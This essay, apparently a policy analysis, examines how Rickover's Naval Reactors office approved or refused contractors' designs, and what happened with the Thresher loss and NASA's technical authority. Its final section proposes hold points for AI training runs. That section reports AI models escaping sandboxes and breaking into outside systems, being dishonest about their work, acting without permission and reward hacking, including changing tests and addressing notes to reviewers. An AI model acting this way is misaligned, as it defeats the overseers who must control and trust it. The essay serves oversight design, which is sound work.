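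Rickover almost never hired experienced people from universities, engineering companies or other parts of the government. Duncan mentions three exceptions: a lawyer, a man from the State Department and a physicist who had worked for one of the program's contractors. As a result, few reviewers had loyalties to a former employer, but few had ever designed a reactor.

Rickover also taught the contractors' executives. Westinghouse officials, including the chairman of the board, attended a course every Monday night for twenty weeks, and Rickover arranged similar courses for General Electric and his other major contractors. He expected executives to learn only enough to know when they needed advice. This training probably also made it harder for a laboratory manager to convince his superiors that an objection from Washington was nonsense.

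### Laboratories with one customer

In the early 1950s Rickover dealt with three laboratories that depended on him to different degrees. Westinghouse had created Bettis for the Navy project, and Westinghouse's president, Gwilym Price, was determined to make the project succeed. Hewlett and Duncan report that Bettis was always willing to do what was necessary to build the submarine, even when it disagreed with headquarters' methods.

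Argonne was older and had many other duties for the Atomic Energy Commission. Its director, Walter Zinn, took care to keep Rickover from gaining the influence he had at Bettis. When Argonne's work on the Mark I ended, Zinn had little interest in further work as a subordinate research contractor for the Navy.

Knolls was somewhere in between. General Electric wanted to develop a commercial power reactor, and the laboratory did not owe its existence to the Navy. Its main job for Rickover was the Mark A, the prototype of a sodium-cooled reactor for the submarine *Seawolf*. Rickover's staff complained that the physicists in charge treated the Mark A as a research facility and felt no urgency about finishing it. Some people at Knolls thought the constant criticism meant the Navy did not really want the submarine.

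In March 1951 Rickover told General Electric officials that the management of Knolls was unsatisfactory. The company reorganized the laboratory in June but gave him only two days' notice. It also kept research and engineering under separate vice-presidents, the division he had objected to. The following January his project officer for the Mark A was still complaining of "mutual suspicion and distrust".

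This comparison suggests that a laboratory with other work could resist Rickover more easily, but the laboratories also differed in other ways, such as whether physicists or engineers ran them. Bettis depended on Rickover for work, but that did not make it a good partner, since its engineers distrusted headquarters in 1951 too.

Once Bettis and Knolls worked only for Naval Reactors, neither could sell a rejected design to anyone else or move its best engineers to a less demanding customer's project. A laboratory with other customers might have given the Navy its weaker engineers or lost interest in the work, as Argonne did.

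Naval Reactors also depended on the laboratories, since it had only two and could not quickly build a third. But the government owned the sites, so it could change the company that ran them without starting a new laboratory. According to NNSA, Fluor had a three-month transition in 2018 before taking over, and its contract had an initial term of five years. The risk of losing the contract gave the company a strong reason to satisfy headquarters. It probably mattered less to the engineers, most of whom presumably kept their jobs when the company changed.

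Shipbuilders were harder to control, at least over money. In the 1970s Electric Boat, Newport News and Litton Industries, which owned a third shipyard, submitted large claims to recover cost overruns. Rickover thought many of the claims were false and had his staff collect evidence. His allegations of fraud were still under government review when he left. Electric Boat was the country's main submarine builder, so the Navy could not easily switch to another.

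In 1985 John Lehman, the Secretary of the Navy, censured Rickover for taking gratuities from contractors, mostly from General Dynamics, Electric Boat's parent company. Most were business travel and lodging, and small gifts that Rickover gave to others. Lehman found no evidence that the gratuities had led Rickover to lower his standards, and the long fight over claims supports that finding. Still, Rickover had forbidden his field staff even to socialize with contractors.

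### Control of the money and the metal

Headquarters had its own business section, so an engineer who rejected a design did not have to persuade an outside purchasing office to stop paying for it. If another office had controlled the money, a contractor could have appealed to officials who cared more about cost and schedule than about corrosion.

Captain Edward Beach, the former submarine commander who wrote the foreword to Duncan's book, thought industry feared Rickover because he personally controlled huge sums for research, engineering and construction. Beach had no obvious reason to exaggerate this fear, since he admired Rickover and had helped him get started.

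Contractors probably also found a refusal easier to accept when the government paid for the work. It funded the work at Bettis, so a redesign presumably cost Westinghouse little. A shipyard that had to redo work might lose money on the contract, which may be one reason the worst fights were with shipbuilders.

Control of the budget was not enough if another office controlled an essential material. In 1949 Rickover needed zirconium for the Mark I, but the Commission had put its New York office in charge of buying it. Geiger had to send requests from Pittsburgh through a chain of offices. Rickover grew impatient, although his own staff had not yet settled the precise specifications.

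In March 1950 Rickover asked for authority to deal directly with the producers. Lawrence Hafstad, who directed the Commission's reactor development, was reluctant because he thought that Rickover was pushing too fast and that experiments at Oak Ridge would improve the cheaper sponge. The Commission nevertheless gave Rickover the authority in May.

On July 11 Rickover's staff reported that the best chance of getting enough metal was to build a plant at Bettis to make the purer crystal bar. Geiger had already found a way to fit this into the Westinghouse contract. Rickover authorized the plant on July 13, with a capacity of 3,000 pounds a month, and it was running a little more than twelve weeks later.

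The plant made it practical for Rickover to refuse bad metal. Without it, he might have had to either use sponge that corroded unpredictably or delay his own project for a long time. Hafstad was partly right, because manufacturers later used sponge to make the zirconium alloys for the *Nautilus*, and Hewlett and Duncan think the Commission's slower approach would eventually have worked. But Rickover needed metal for the Mark I sooner.

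Taking over the supply also had a drawback, since Rickover was now judging metal from a plant he had ordered. The other offices would not have let him do the same for everything, and Hewlett and Duncan note that a project that tried to control every activity and material it needed would eventually come into conflict with the Commission and the Navy.

### Two jobs and friends in Congress

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the Commission responsible for nuclear research and development, while the Navy built the ships. Rickover held a post in each organization, so a laboratory could not object that the Navy had no authority over research. In 1979 he told a House subcommittee that the arrangement would have failed if one Commission official had been responsible for the program and another for the laboratories.

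Neither of Rickover's posts was secure. In 1953 the Navy passed him over for promotion to admiral, which would have forced him to retire before the *Nautilus* was finished. The Senate held up the Navy's whole list of new admirals until the Secretary of the Navy ordered a special board, which promoted him. He faced retirement again in 1962, and Senator Henry Jackson urged President Kennedy to let him stay.

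From 1964 the heads of the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission had to agree every two years to keep Rickover. In negotiating the first reappointment, the Navy wanted to reduce his authority, particularly over the choice of officers for nuclear ships. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the Commission for Congress, helped arrange a compromise. If Congress had not protected Rickover, Westinghouse and General Electric would probably have dealt with a succession of naval officers who each soon moved on.

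Duncan says that Rickover and his advisers were also wary of taking on an issue they could not win. Their record of winning may therefore make them look more powerful than they were.

President Reagan put the arrangement into Executive Order 12344 on February 1, 1982, the day a new director took over. The order requires one person with a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion to head the program in both departments (Reagan Library, 1982). The director can be a civilian or a naval officer and serves for eight years. He directly supervises Bettis and Knolls, sets and enforces reactor safety standards, and has direct access to the Secretaries of both departments.

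The order also made the director much harder to remove. Either official who reappointed Rickover could have ended his tenure by refusing to renew it. Under the order, the Secretaries of Energy and the Navy must both agree to end the director's term early. A contractor who wanted a new director would therefore have to convince both departments.

In October 1984 Congress provided that the order would remain in force until changed by law, so a later president cannot cancel it by signing another order. According to the U.S. Code, the 1999 law that created the National Nuclear Security Administration left the order in force except for some specified changes. In December 2025 Congress replaced the 1984 provision with the same rule in Title 10, the part of the Code that covers the armed forces. But the order does not guarantee the office a budget or a set number of engineers, so Congress could weaken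 the office without changing the director's authority.

### Fines as a last resort

Under the Price-Anderson Act, the government covers its nuclear contractors' liability to the public for nuclear accidents. Amendments in 1988 let the Department of Energy fine these contractors for breaking nuclear safety requirements. The Department of Energy's *Price Anderson Amendments Act of 1988* (1994), a letter and policy that Bruce DeMars signed as director of Naval Reactors, explains how his office would use this power.

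The maximum civil fine was then $100,000 for each violation. A knowing and willful violation that caused a nuclear accident, or would have caused one if nobody had noticed it, could bring a criminal fine of up to $25,000, two years in prison, or both. Only the director could impose a civil fine, and the contractor could appeal. DeMars planned to keep relying on close supervision, established procedures and the contracts. He would use fines only in an "egregious situation" that these could not correct, and only if the contractor's fault was "clear and certain".

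The director had to consider whether the contractor had reported and corrected the violation, and whether responsible Naval Reactors staff had known about it or approved it. A contractor therefore had a possible defense if headquarters had accepted its actions. Auditors could call something a "violation" in an ordinary audit without starting a penalty case, which presumably made it easier for them to write frankly and for contractors to admit mistakes.

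DeMars's letter also stated that the policy was within the scope of existing contracts and authorized no delay or extra cost.

Fines are unlikely to explain why contractors accepted refusals. Headquarters had been rejecting designs for more than forty years before DeMars issued the policy on fines, and a $100,000 fine was very little for a company running a large laboratory. The fines were also for breaking a safety requirement, and proposing a poor design or arguing with headquarters about it did not break one.

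An award fee, which depends on how well the government thinks a contractor has performed, could put more regular pressure on the laboratories. NNSA's summary of the contract with Fluor does not mention one, so it is unclear whether the company earns less when headquarters is dissatisfied.

### After Rickover

Rickover doubted that the program would succeed without his constant pressure. Lehman announced at the end of 1981 that he would not reappoint Rickover, and Admiral Kinnaird McKee took over the following February. Rickover had selected McKee for the nuclear program, and McKee had commanded a nuclear submarine and worked at headquarters from 1964 to 1966. McKee promised Congress that he would not lower standards.

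Two years after Rickover left, nearly all of his senior staff were still there, and Duncan took this as evidence that the principles had outlasted him. The evidence is fairly weak, because many of them had already stayed for twenty years and all of them had learned the job under Rickover. It does at least show that they were not staying only for him.

NASA's comparison is better evidence because it was made in 2003, 21 years after Rickover left, when headquarters was still sometimes changing contractors' proposals substantially. Headquarters could evidently overrule a laboratory without him. But his influence may have lasted. Someone who joined from college at 22 in 1981 would have been only 44 in 2003, and Admiral Bowman, the director at the time, had almost certainly entered the program while Rickover was choosing its officers.

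The same recruit would now be about 67, so nearly everyone at headquarters must have joined after Rickover left. Their record would be the best test of whether the system depended on him, but little information about them is public. Headquarters had few empty posts in fiscal year 2025, which does not suggest a collapse in staffing, but the Department of Energy does not report how long engineers stay or how many leave for industry. If the average stay had fallen from fifteen years to five, the director would still have the legal power to reject a design, but fewer of his engineers would know why headquarters had rejected a similar one before.

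## The safety record, the failures and the attempts to copy the method

By January 1982, a month before Rickover's successor took over, naval reactors had run for more than 2,300 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year) and driven ships 49 million miles. By the program's own account, none had ever had a reactor accident. In June 2025 Naval Reactors (2025) reported that both totals had more than tripled, to over 7,600 reactor-years and 177 million miles, with 97 reactors in operation. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) gives the distance as more than 179 million miles by April 2026.

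Reactor-years are a better measure of safety than miles, since a reactor can have an accident while the ship is tied to a pier. A record of no accidents in 7,600 reactor-years is impressive, but even if the true rate were one accident in about 2,500 reactor-years, there would be a five percent chance of such a record. With 97 reactors, that rate would mean an accident about every 26 years. This calculation assumes a constant risk, although the designs and crews changed a great deal.

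The claim also depends on what counts as a reactor accident. The program doesn't count the sinkings of the nuclear submarines *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968, which killed everyone aboard.

Figures on radiation exposure may be more informative, because people work with radiation every day and poor control would soon raise their doses. In May 1979 Rickover told a House subcommittee that total exposure in 1978 was about a quarter of its 1966 peak, although the number of nuclear ships had nearly doubled. Nobody in the program had exceeded its annual limit of 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) since 1967. In 1978 the average shipyard worker received a quarter of a rem, and the average ship operator received a tenth of a rem.

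Ordinary injuries are also rare at the laboratories and training sites. Naval Reactors recorded 0.73 cases per 200,000 hours of work in 2025, while the rate for all American industry was 2.6 in 2024. The comparison makes the program look somewhat safer than it is, because many laboratory employees work at desks. Naval Reactors also sets the safety rules at the laboratories, enforces them and publishes the results.

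### Outside reviews

Outsiders have checked parts of the program. Rickover told the subcommittee that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, and its expert advisory committee independently reviewed the safety of nuclear ships. In 1976 the Commission also reviewed a plan to run the Shippingport power station with a new core designed to produce more fuel than it used. It found that the plant could operate safely provided Naval Reactors stayed in control, so it evidently thought the people supervising the plant mattered as well as the design.

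In 1991 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that it had found no significant deficiencies in environmental, health and safety practices at the laboratories and prototype sites. The result was notable because the agency had repeatedly criticized other Department of Energy sites, but the review did not cover reactor designs at sea.

The White House budget office's 2005 assessment, *National Nuclear Security Administration*, gave Naval Reactors the top rating, "Effective". That rating covered goals, management and efficiency as well as results, so it is weak evidence about safety.

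### Other explanations for the record

None of these reviews could show how much of the safety record came from central approval. Naval Reactors did many other things that should make accidents less likely. After it replaced the *Seawolf*'s sodium-cooled reactor, it used pressurized-water reactors in every American nuclear submarine, so its engineers spent decades learning about one kind of plant. Operators trained for a year before joining their first nuclear ship. Rickover's designers planned for the worst credible conditions instead of average ones and tested new plants on land first.

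All of this cost money, and Rickover said Congress had fully supported him for more than thirty years. A program with the same approval rules but less money might have had to skip the prototypes.

There is also no good comparison group. The Soviet navy had several fatal reactor accidents, but it differed in its designs, factories, crews and deadlines as well as in how it approved reactors. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from counting the American program's near misses. Rickover thought it was a mistake to look for the one element of the program that mattered, since each depended on the others. If he was right, the record cannot show what approval would achieve on its own.

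The two main histories are detailed but not independent. Rickover urged Hewlett and Duncan to write the first. It stops at 1962 because later disputes, such as his fight with the Secretary of Defense over nuclear surface ships, were still too recent to judge.

Duncan, who wrote the second book, was attached to Rickover's office and expected that some people would refuse to talk to him for that reason. Rickover would not discuss current disputes with him in detail. By the end, Duncan had concluded that Rickover was "a great man". The book does include bad audits, failed components and harsh words from opponents, and Rickover died before he could read the finished manuscript. However, Captain Beach calls its account of the *Thresher* "careful, defensive" in his foreword, so other evidence is particularly useful there.

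### The loss of the *Thresher*

The *Thresher* was the first of a class of attack submarines that the Navy wanted to dive much deeper than earlier ones. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, a private association, its test depth (the greatest depth at which it was supposed to operate) was reportedly 1,300 feet, compared with 700 for previous designs. The ship's reactor plant was an existing type, so Naval Reactors was responsible only for the reactor and its supporting systems. The Bureau of Ships and the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard were responsible for the rest.

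Shipyards could apply different standards to two parts of the same submarine. In late 1959 the officer in charge of nuclear work at the Mare Island yard found cracked hull welds that had passed inspection. Rickover made the yard replace every weld around the reactor compartment, even though workers had to dismantle some of the reactor plant to reach them. In the rest of the hull, the yard checked a sample of welds and repaired only the bad ones in the sample.

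The *Thresher*'s weak point was the piping that carried seawater. Many of its joints were brazed with a silver alloy, and for years nobody had a reliable way to check such a joint without cutting it open. In November 1960 one failed on another Portsmouth submarine, the *Barbel*, near its test depth. The yard had installed a pipe of the wrong material. The *Barbel* surfaced in three minutes, but by then it had taken on about eighteen tons of water.

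By the time the *Thresher* returned to Portsmouth in July 1962 for repairs and new equipment, the Navy had an ultrasonic test for these joints. The Bureau told the yard to test as many as possible. Duncan reports that the yard tested 145 old joints and found 20 of them, or 13.8 percent, below the minimum standard. The yard then stopped testing old joints because the ship was behind schedule, and it did not tell the Bureau. According to another U.S. Naval Institute article, the ship's critical systems had 3,326 silver-brazed joints of two inches or more. If the untested joints were as bad as the tested ones, several hundred were below standard, though a substandard joint would not necessarily leak.

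On April 10, 1963, the *Thresher* began its first deep dive after leaving the shipyard. Its crew reported "minor difficulties" by underwater telephone and said they were trying to force the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air. A few minutes later the navigator of the escort ship heard the submarine break up. All 129 people aboard died.

The Navy's court of inquiry thought that a pipe had probably leaked in the engine room, and that the water had short-circuited electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. Without the reactor, the ship could not drive itself to the surface. When the court tested the ballast system on a sister ship, the *Tinosa*, at the pier, ice blocked the strainers in the air valves in about thirty seconds.

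If the court was right, the accident began in piping that Rickover did not control. The court also found that the nuclear part of the ship had higher standards of design and quality assurance, and stricter administrative control, than the rest. Because the same yard had worked on both parts, the ship is probably the best available comparison of Rickover's methods with the ordinary ones. But it is only one ship, and Naval Reactors' own rules may have contributed to the loss.

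After an automatic shutdown, the procedure was to cut off steam to the engine room, which stopped the main engines. Rickover acknowledged to the court that a reactor in this state still held enough heat to bring the submarine to the surface. Naval Reactors had written an emergency procedure for using that heat, but approved the procedure for general use only after the *Thresher* sank. According to a former crew member of the *George Washington*, whose account the U.S. Naval Institute published, the captain's standing orders already kept the steam flowing in some emergencies, and Rickover allowed it.

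Naval Reactors presumably had technical questions to settle first. For example, drawing steam from a reactor cools the water inside, and cooler water favors the chain reaction. But the ship needed its engines more than usual at that depth, and its crew had no approved way to keep them running. Withholding approval may not have been the safe choice here, though headquarters normally treated it that way.

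Rear Admiral John Maurer, who spoke for the submarine fleet, told Congress's atomic energy committee that rigid reactor procedures might have deprived the *Thresher* of its chance to recover. Rickover replied that the procedures were for normal operation and that nobody would obey them while the ship sank. His instructions did say that they did not limit a captain in an emergency, but a crew that had practiced one response might not have thought of another in the few minutes available.

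The reactor's coolant pumps are another point of dispute. At fast speed they needed power from generators that ran on the reactor's steam. If the generators stopped, the pumps would stop too, and the reactor would shut down. At slow speed the battery could keep the pumps running. Before the ship's first trials in 1961, Rickover had agreed to run them at fast speed so that the ship could accelerate immediately in an emergency. The submarine force was not advised to use slow speed on deep dives until after the ship was lost.

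Nobody knows for certain that the pumps stopped. The evidence came from distant underwater microphones, and Naval Reactors called it inconclusive. One article for the U.S. Naval Institute alleges that two commanders, probably acting for Naval Reactors, tried to intimidate an expert witness who was sure that the pumps had stopped. Duncan, whose account is more favorable to Naval Reactors, reports that the court pieced together its "most probable" sequence from several computer runs, and that in a later run with revised assumptions, the submarine reached the surface. He also doubts that the crew would have called a leak that stopped the reactor a minor difficulty, though that seems a lot to infer from two words on a poor telephone line.

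The 1963 test dive had even less supervision. The new captain and his executive officer, neither of whom had experience in deep-diving submarines, planned a fast first dive, and no senior officer reviewed the plan. The captain had told Rickover's engineer that the reactor plant had no outstanding problems, so nobody from Naval Reactors went along. Rickover had been aboard for the 1961 deep dive, and he testified that the original plan for it was unsafe and that he had it changed to allow more time.

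Rickover's high standards for officers may also have contributed to this inexperience. Vice Admiral William Smedberg, the chief of naval personnel, testified that Rickover had accepted few of the experienced diesel submarine officers the Navy nominated. Rickover thought many of the rejected officers had habits unsuited to nuclear power. The rejections left the Navy short of people to command its nuclear ships, and it had moved the *Thresher*'s previous captain and executive officer to other posts just before the trials.

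In June 1963 the Bureau of Ships set up a submarine safety program, later known as SUBSAFE. The Bureau required shipyards to weld critical pipes or test the joints ultrasonically, keep detailed records and fit a simpler emergency system for blowing the tanks. It also began auditing the yards. Rickover pointed out that he had always required written procedures, records and audits for nuclear work. SUBSAFE was therefore partly an extension of his methods to the rest of the submarine, but it did not give Naval Reactors control of the hull.

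### Smaller and cheaper reactors

Critics said Rickover's control kept the Navy from getting smaller and cheaper reactors. He did not deny turning down many such proposals. He told the 1979 subcommittee that the designs varied widely but all sacrificed conservative engineering for better performance on paper, and that they would have been unsafe in a warship.

Rickover gave radiation shielding as an example. Removing 100 tons of it from a typical submarine would make the ship only two percent lighter but expose the crew to ten times as much radiation. That is a good reason to keep the shielding, but it doesn't show that every rejected reactor was a bad one, because a different core or steam plant might have saved weight without exposing the crew to more radiation. Rickover judged these proposals himself, and contractors had no other Navy office to go to for a prototype of a design he rejected,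 so nobody can now compare those designs with the reactors he built.

The cost of nuclear power limited where the Navy used it. In early 1959 the Secretary of the Navy asked Congress for an oil-fired aircraft carrier because he did not think the extra endurance of a nuclear one was worth another $120 million. By 1979 the Navy had eight nuclear cruisers in service and one more under construction, but it has since retired all of them. A cheaper reactor might have changed some of these decisions, if anyone could have built one as reliable.

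Rickover sometimes wanted a larger reactor than other officers did. In the late 1960s Bettis was developing a very powerful one that had no ship, and Rickover proposed it for the Navy's next missile submarine, the *Trident*. He argued that such a heavy submarine would need the power to keep from sinking too deep after an accident. The office in charge of the missiles wanted to consider a smaller ship with the reactor plant already in use. The Navy eventually chose a new reactor with power between the two, so Rickover could lose an argument about size, at least when another strong office was involved.

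The first *Trident* submarine, the *Ohio*, was about two and a half years late and cost about $1.2 billion, 50 percent more than the Navy had estimated. Duncan attributes this to inflation, contractors' mistakes, labor troubles, design changes and faults in government-supplied equipment. He does not say how much of this, if any, the reactor caused. Rickover had told the Deputy Secretary of Defense in 1971 that the ship could be at sea in 1977 if all went well, but it entered service in November 1981.

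There is also evidence that caution did not prevent all innovation. Rickover's program built submarines with electric drive, a submarine whose reactor coolant could circulate by natural convection, and a small nuclear research vessel. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who often fought with Rickover, conceded in 1976 that nobody could accuse Rickover of producing "a lemon".

### Late work and false records since 2000

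Public evidence of recent trouble mostly concerns shipyards and crews, not the approval of reactor designs. The Washington Examiner's *Navy attack submarine maintenance has been done on time just 11%* (2026) reports a finding by the Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) that the four public shipyards took longer than planned on 89 percent of major maintenance jobs on attack submarines from fiscal year 2016 through 2025. Much of that work had nothing to do with the reactor, so the figure shows that a good reactor design isn't enough to get a submarine back to sea on time, but not whether Naval Reactors' requirements caused delays.

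Failures have also occurred closer to the reactor. In 2007 the Navy removed the captain of the submarine *Hampton* after finding that sailors had skipped checks of the reactor's water chemistry and falsified the records. In 2014 it expelled at least 34 sailors from the nuclear program for cheating on qualification exams at the Charleston training site. Neither case caused a reactor accident, but Naval Reactors depends heavily on signed records and examinations, and in these cases they were unreliable despite its supervision.

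### Rickover's advice after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania lost coolant, and part of its core melted. Two months later the House subcommittee asked Rickover how he kept naval reactors safe. He declined to judge the accident because the facts were incomplete and there might be lawsuits. He also thought civilian and naval plants differed too much for easy comparison.

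Rickover warned Congress against copying one or two of his procedures. An admiral whose ships had engineering problems had once asked for Rickover's procedure for finding faulty equipment. The admiral got a copy, but it did not solve the problem because he did not understand what was wrong with his ships. Rickover believed people wanted a checklist when they needed managers who knew the technology.

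His own advice was much more demanding. He wanted one person to be responsible for a program from research to repair, and managers who were good engineers before they became managers. He wanted them to admit when a design had failed, even if fixing it would be expensive and cause delays. He also recommended simple plants with large safety margins, frequent audits and long training for operators.

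Most of this was sensible, but an electric utility could not simply adopt it. Rickover had one customer, the Navy, and could order new designs. The utilities had dozens of plants from several manufacturers and had to sell electricity at a price that state regulators would accept. No single director could take responsibility for all the plants.

The nuclear power industry copied a different part of Rickover's approach when the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979. Its first president was Eugene Wilkinson, who had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*. The institute sends experienced people to inspect plants and compare them with high standards, and these inspections resemble Rickover's audits. Unlike his headquarters, the institute did not approve reactor designs. The utilities remained responsible for their own plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission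 kept the legal power to shut plants down.

### NASA's independent technical authority

NASA tried to copy something closer to Naval Reactors' power to refuse. Its engineers were already studying the office when the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on February 1, 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers had gradually begun to treat it as a maintenance problem.

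The board that investigated the accident praised Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE in its report that August. It found that the shuttle program was responsible for safety requirements, cost and schedule, and could waive a safety requirement in order to stay on schedule. The board recommended a separate technical authority that would control the requirements and decide on every waiver. The authority would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

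This differed somewhat from Naval Reactors, where Rickover's technical sections also had to answer for cost and schedule. The board wanted to protect engineers from the managers of an existing program. Rickover's engineers didn't need a separate organization for that, because their own director ran the program. Rebuilding NASA that way would have been very hard, since several large field centers had their own directors and staff.

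By early 2005 NASA had given the new authority to its chief engineer. He delegated it to senior engineers called technical warrant holders, each responsible for a system or an engineering discipline. A shuttle manager who wanted to depart from a requirement needed the relevant warrant holder's approval. The warrant holders' power was fairly close to a Naval Reactors headquarters section's power to withhold concurrence.

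Michael Griffin became NASA's administrator in April 2005 and moved the warrant holders' authority into the field centers' engineering departments the following year. He wanted the centers to be responsible for the quality of their engineering, and the warrant holders had formed a second chain of command beside the engineers' ordinary supervisors. Engineers could still take a disagreement past the program manager, and ultimately to the administrator. The new arrangement was simpler, but it relied more on center directors, who also wanted their centers' projects to succeed.

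A difficult test came in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the accident. NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer recommended against launching until engineers had redesigned some of the remaining foam on the tank. Griffin heard their objections but decided to launch. He was worried about delays to the space station and reasoned that the crew could shelter there if foam damaged the shuttle. The two officials put their disagreement in writing but did not appeal, because they agreed that the danger was mainly to the vehicle, not the crew. *Discovery* flew in July and returned safely.

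## What an office would approve in an AI training run

Griffin could approve or refuse a shuttle launch because it was a single event, and the director of Naval Reactors could do the same with a new reactor's first start-up. An office could also approve or refuse the start of an AI training run, but that would decide fairly little. During 2026 developers stopped runs, restarted them, went back to earlier versions of a model and shelved a finished one. They made nearly all of these decisions after the model existed, usually in response to something a model had done.

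### From pre-training to release

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to text. In pre-training, computers process an enormous amount of text, compare the model's prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the predictions. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but doesn't reliably follow instructions.

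Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be an automatic test or another model. The training software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. An environment is a task together with its tools and grader.

During pre-training, a model only predicts text, but during reinforcement learning it may run programs and use other tools, so it can do damage before training ends. It can also learn to score well without doing the task properly, which developers call reward hacking. For example, if the grader checks only whether a program passes its tests, the model may change the tests.

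Engineers regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. They can test the copy while the run continues, and go back to it if something goes wrong later. Reactor designers had nothing like this, because nobody could return a corroded fuel element to its earlier condition.

When the model seems good enough, the company's employees start using it for their work, and later the company may release it to the public. Companies also test their models throughout this process, and a test can be as dangerous as training. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). The agents escaped from their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An office with authority only over training would have had no authority over that test.

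### The pauses and restarts of 2026

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had concluded this the night before, from tests over the previous few days. So OpenAI already had a model to test when it learned that the stricter rule might apply. It slowed Astra's development and told the White House voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

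By then OpenAI was also dealing with the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported a two-week pause in RL on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned RL run was still on hold while it tested behavior and safeguards in smaller runs. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on August 28 under new security requirements, but on September 1 it was still holding back some small experimental runs.

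OpenAI called the large run "planned" in August and wrote of restarting it in September, so it is unclear whether the run had begun before the hold. An office with power only over the start of a run might have had to settle that question first.

The new requirements did not prevent another escape. On September 20 a model in training used a mistake in the network's DNS settings (DNS turns website names into addresses) to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for eleven days, as IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet.

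Later in September OpenAI shelved the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems explained why. The new model was dishonest about what it had done more often than GPT-6 Astra was. It also went ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through more RL, so the decision stopped one product without discarding the pre-training.

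Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a normal business decision because the model would not have been good for users. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of restraint, since a company has its own reasons not to sell a model that misleads its customers. A company would find it harder to withhold a model that its customers wanted but that endangered other people.

Anthropic, a rival developer, described similar decisions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February, during RL on Mythos Preview, the company's staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, which lost three days of training, and changed the environments.

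In April, Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than ten percent of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. It also paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks after the summer's incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during outside tests. Most RL had resumed by the end of August.

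Almost everything known about these decisions comes from the two companies, which had good reason to want to look careful after the incidents. Their accounts cannot show how many similar problems they missed or let pass. But the companies had little reason to invent these faults. None of the faults would have been visible in a plan submitted before training began.

### Five hold points

An office could divide its approval among several hold points, stages at which work must stop until the office agrees to its continuation:

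| Hold point | Document | Possible evidence | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | Run plan | Dates, computing power, data, forecast of ability, protection of the weights | The company waits, changes the plan or trains a smaller model |
| Before RL | Safety case for training | Reviews of environments, attempts to break the sandbox, tests of monitoring | The base model stays in storage or goes into smaller experiments |
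| At a few set checkpoints, and before any restart | Checkpoint report | Tests of the saved copy, alerts, the cause of any stop | The run stays stopped or goes back to an earlier checkpoint |
| Before internal use | Access request | Behavior tests, lists of users and tools | The model stays in its sandbox |
| Before release | Release case | Experience from internal use, tests of resistance to misuse | The public does not get the model; employees may keep it |

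The first document would be the easiest to write. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists what a company could tell trusted partners before a run, including the expected dates, the amount of computation, a description of the data, the expected capability and whether it approaches a risk threshold. The company would also explain how it planned to monitor the run. The office would mostly check that the company had prepared for the model it expected to get.

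The second document, a safety case, is more demanding. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions to develop a model as well as to deploy it. The argument starts with a main claim, for example that a run will not damage anyone else's computers. Narrower claims support it, such as that the model cannot reach the internet and that a monitor would detect it if it did. Each narrower claim has its own evidence. This form suits a small office, because a reviewer can reject one claim and name the missing evidence without redoing the whole analysis.

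OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for nuclear power is difficult. The guidelines apply only to RL, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, so the company would need other rules for internal use and release.

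The proposed review has much in common with Naval Reactors' practice. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second member of the team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent, which includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must answer the dissent. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The company must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a flaw that invalidates the case.

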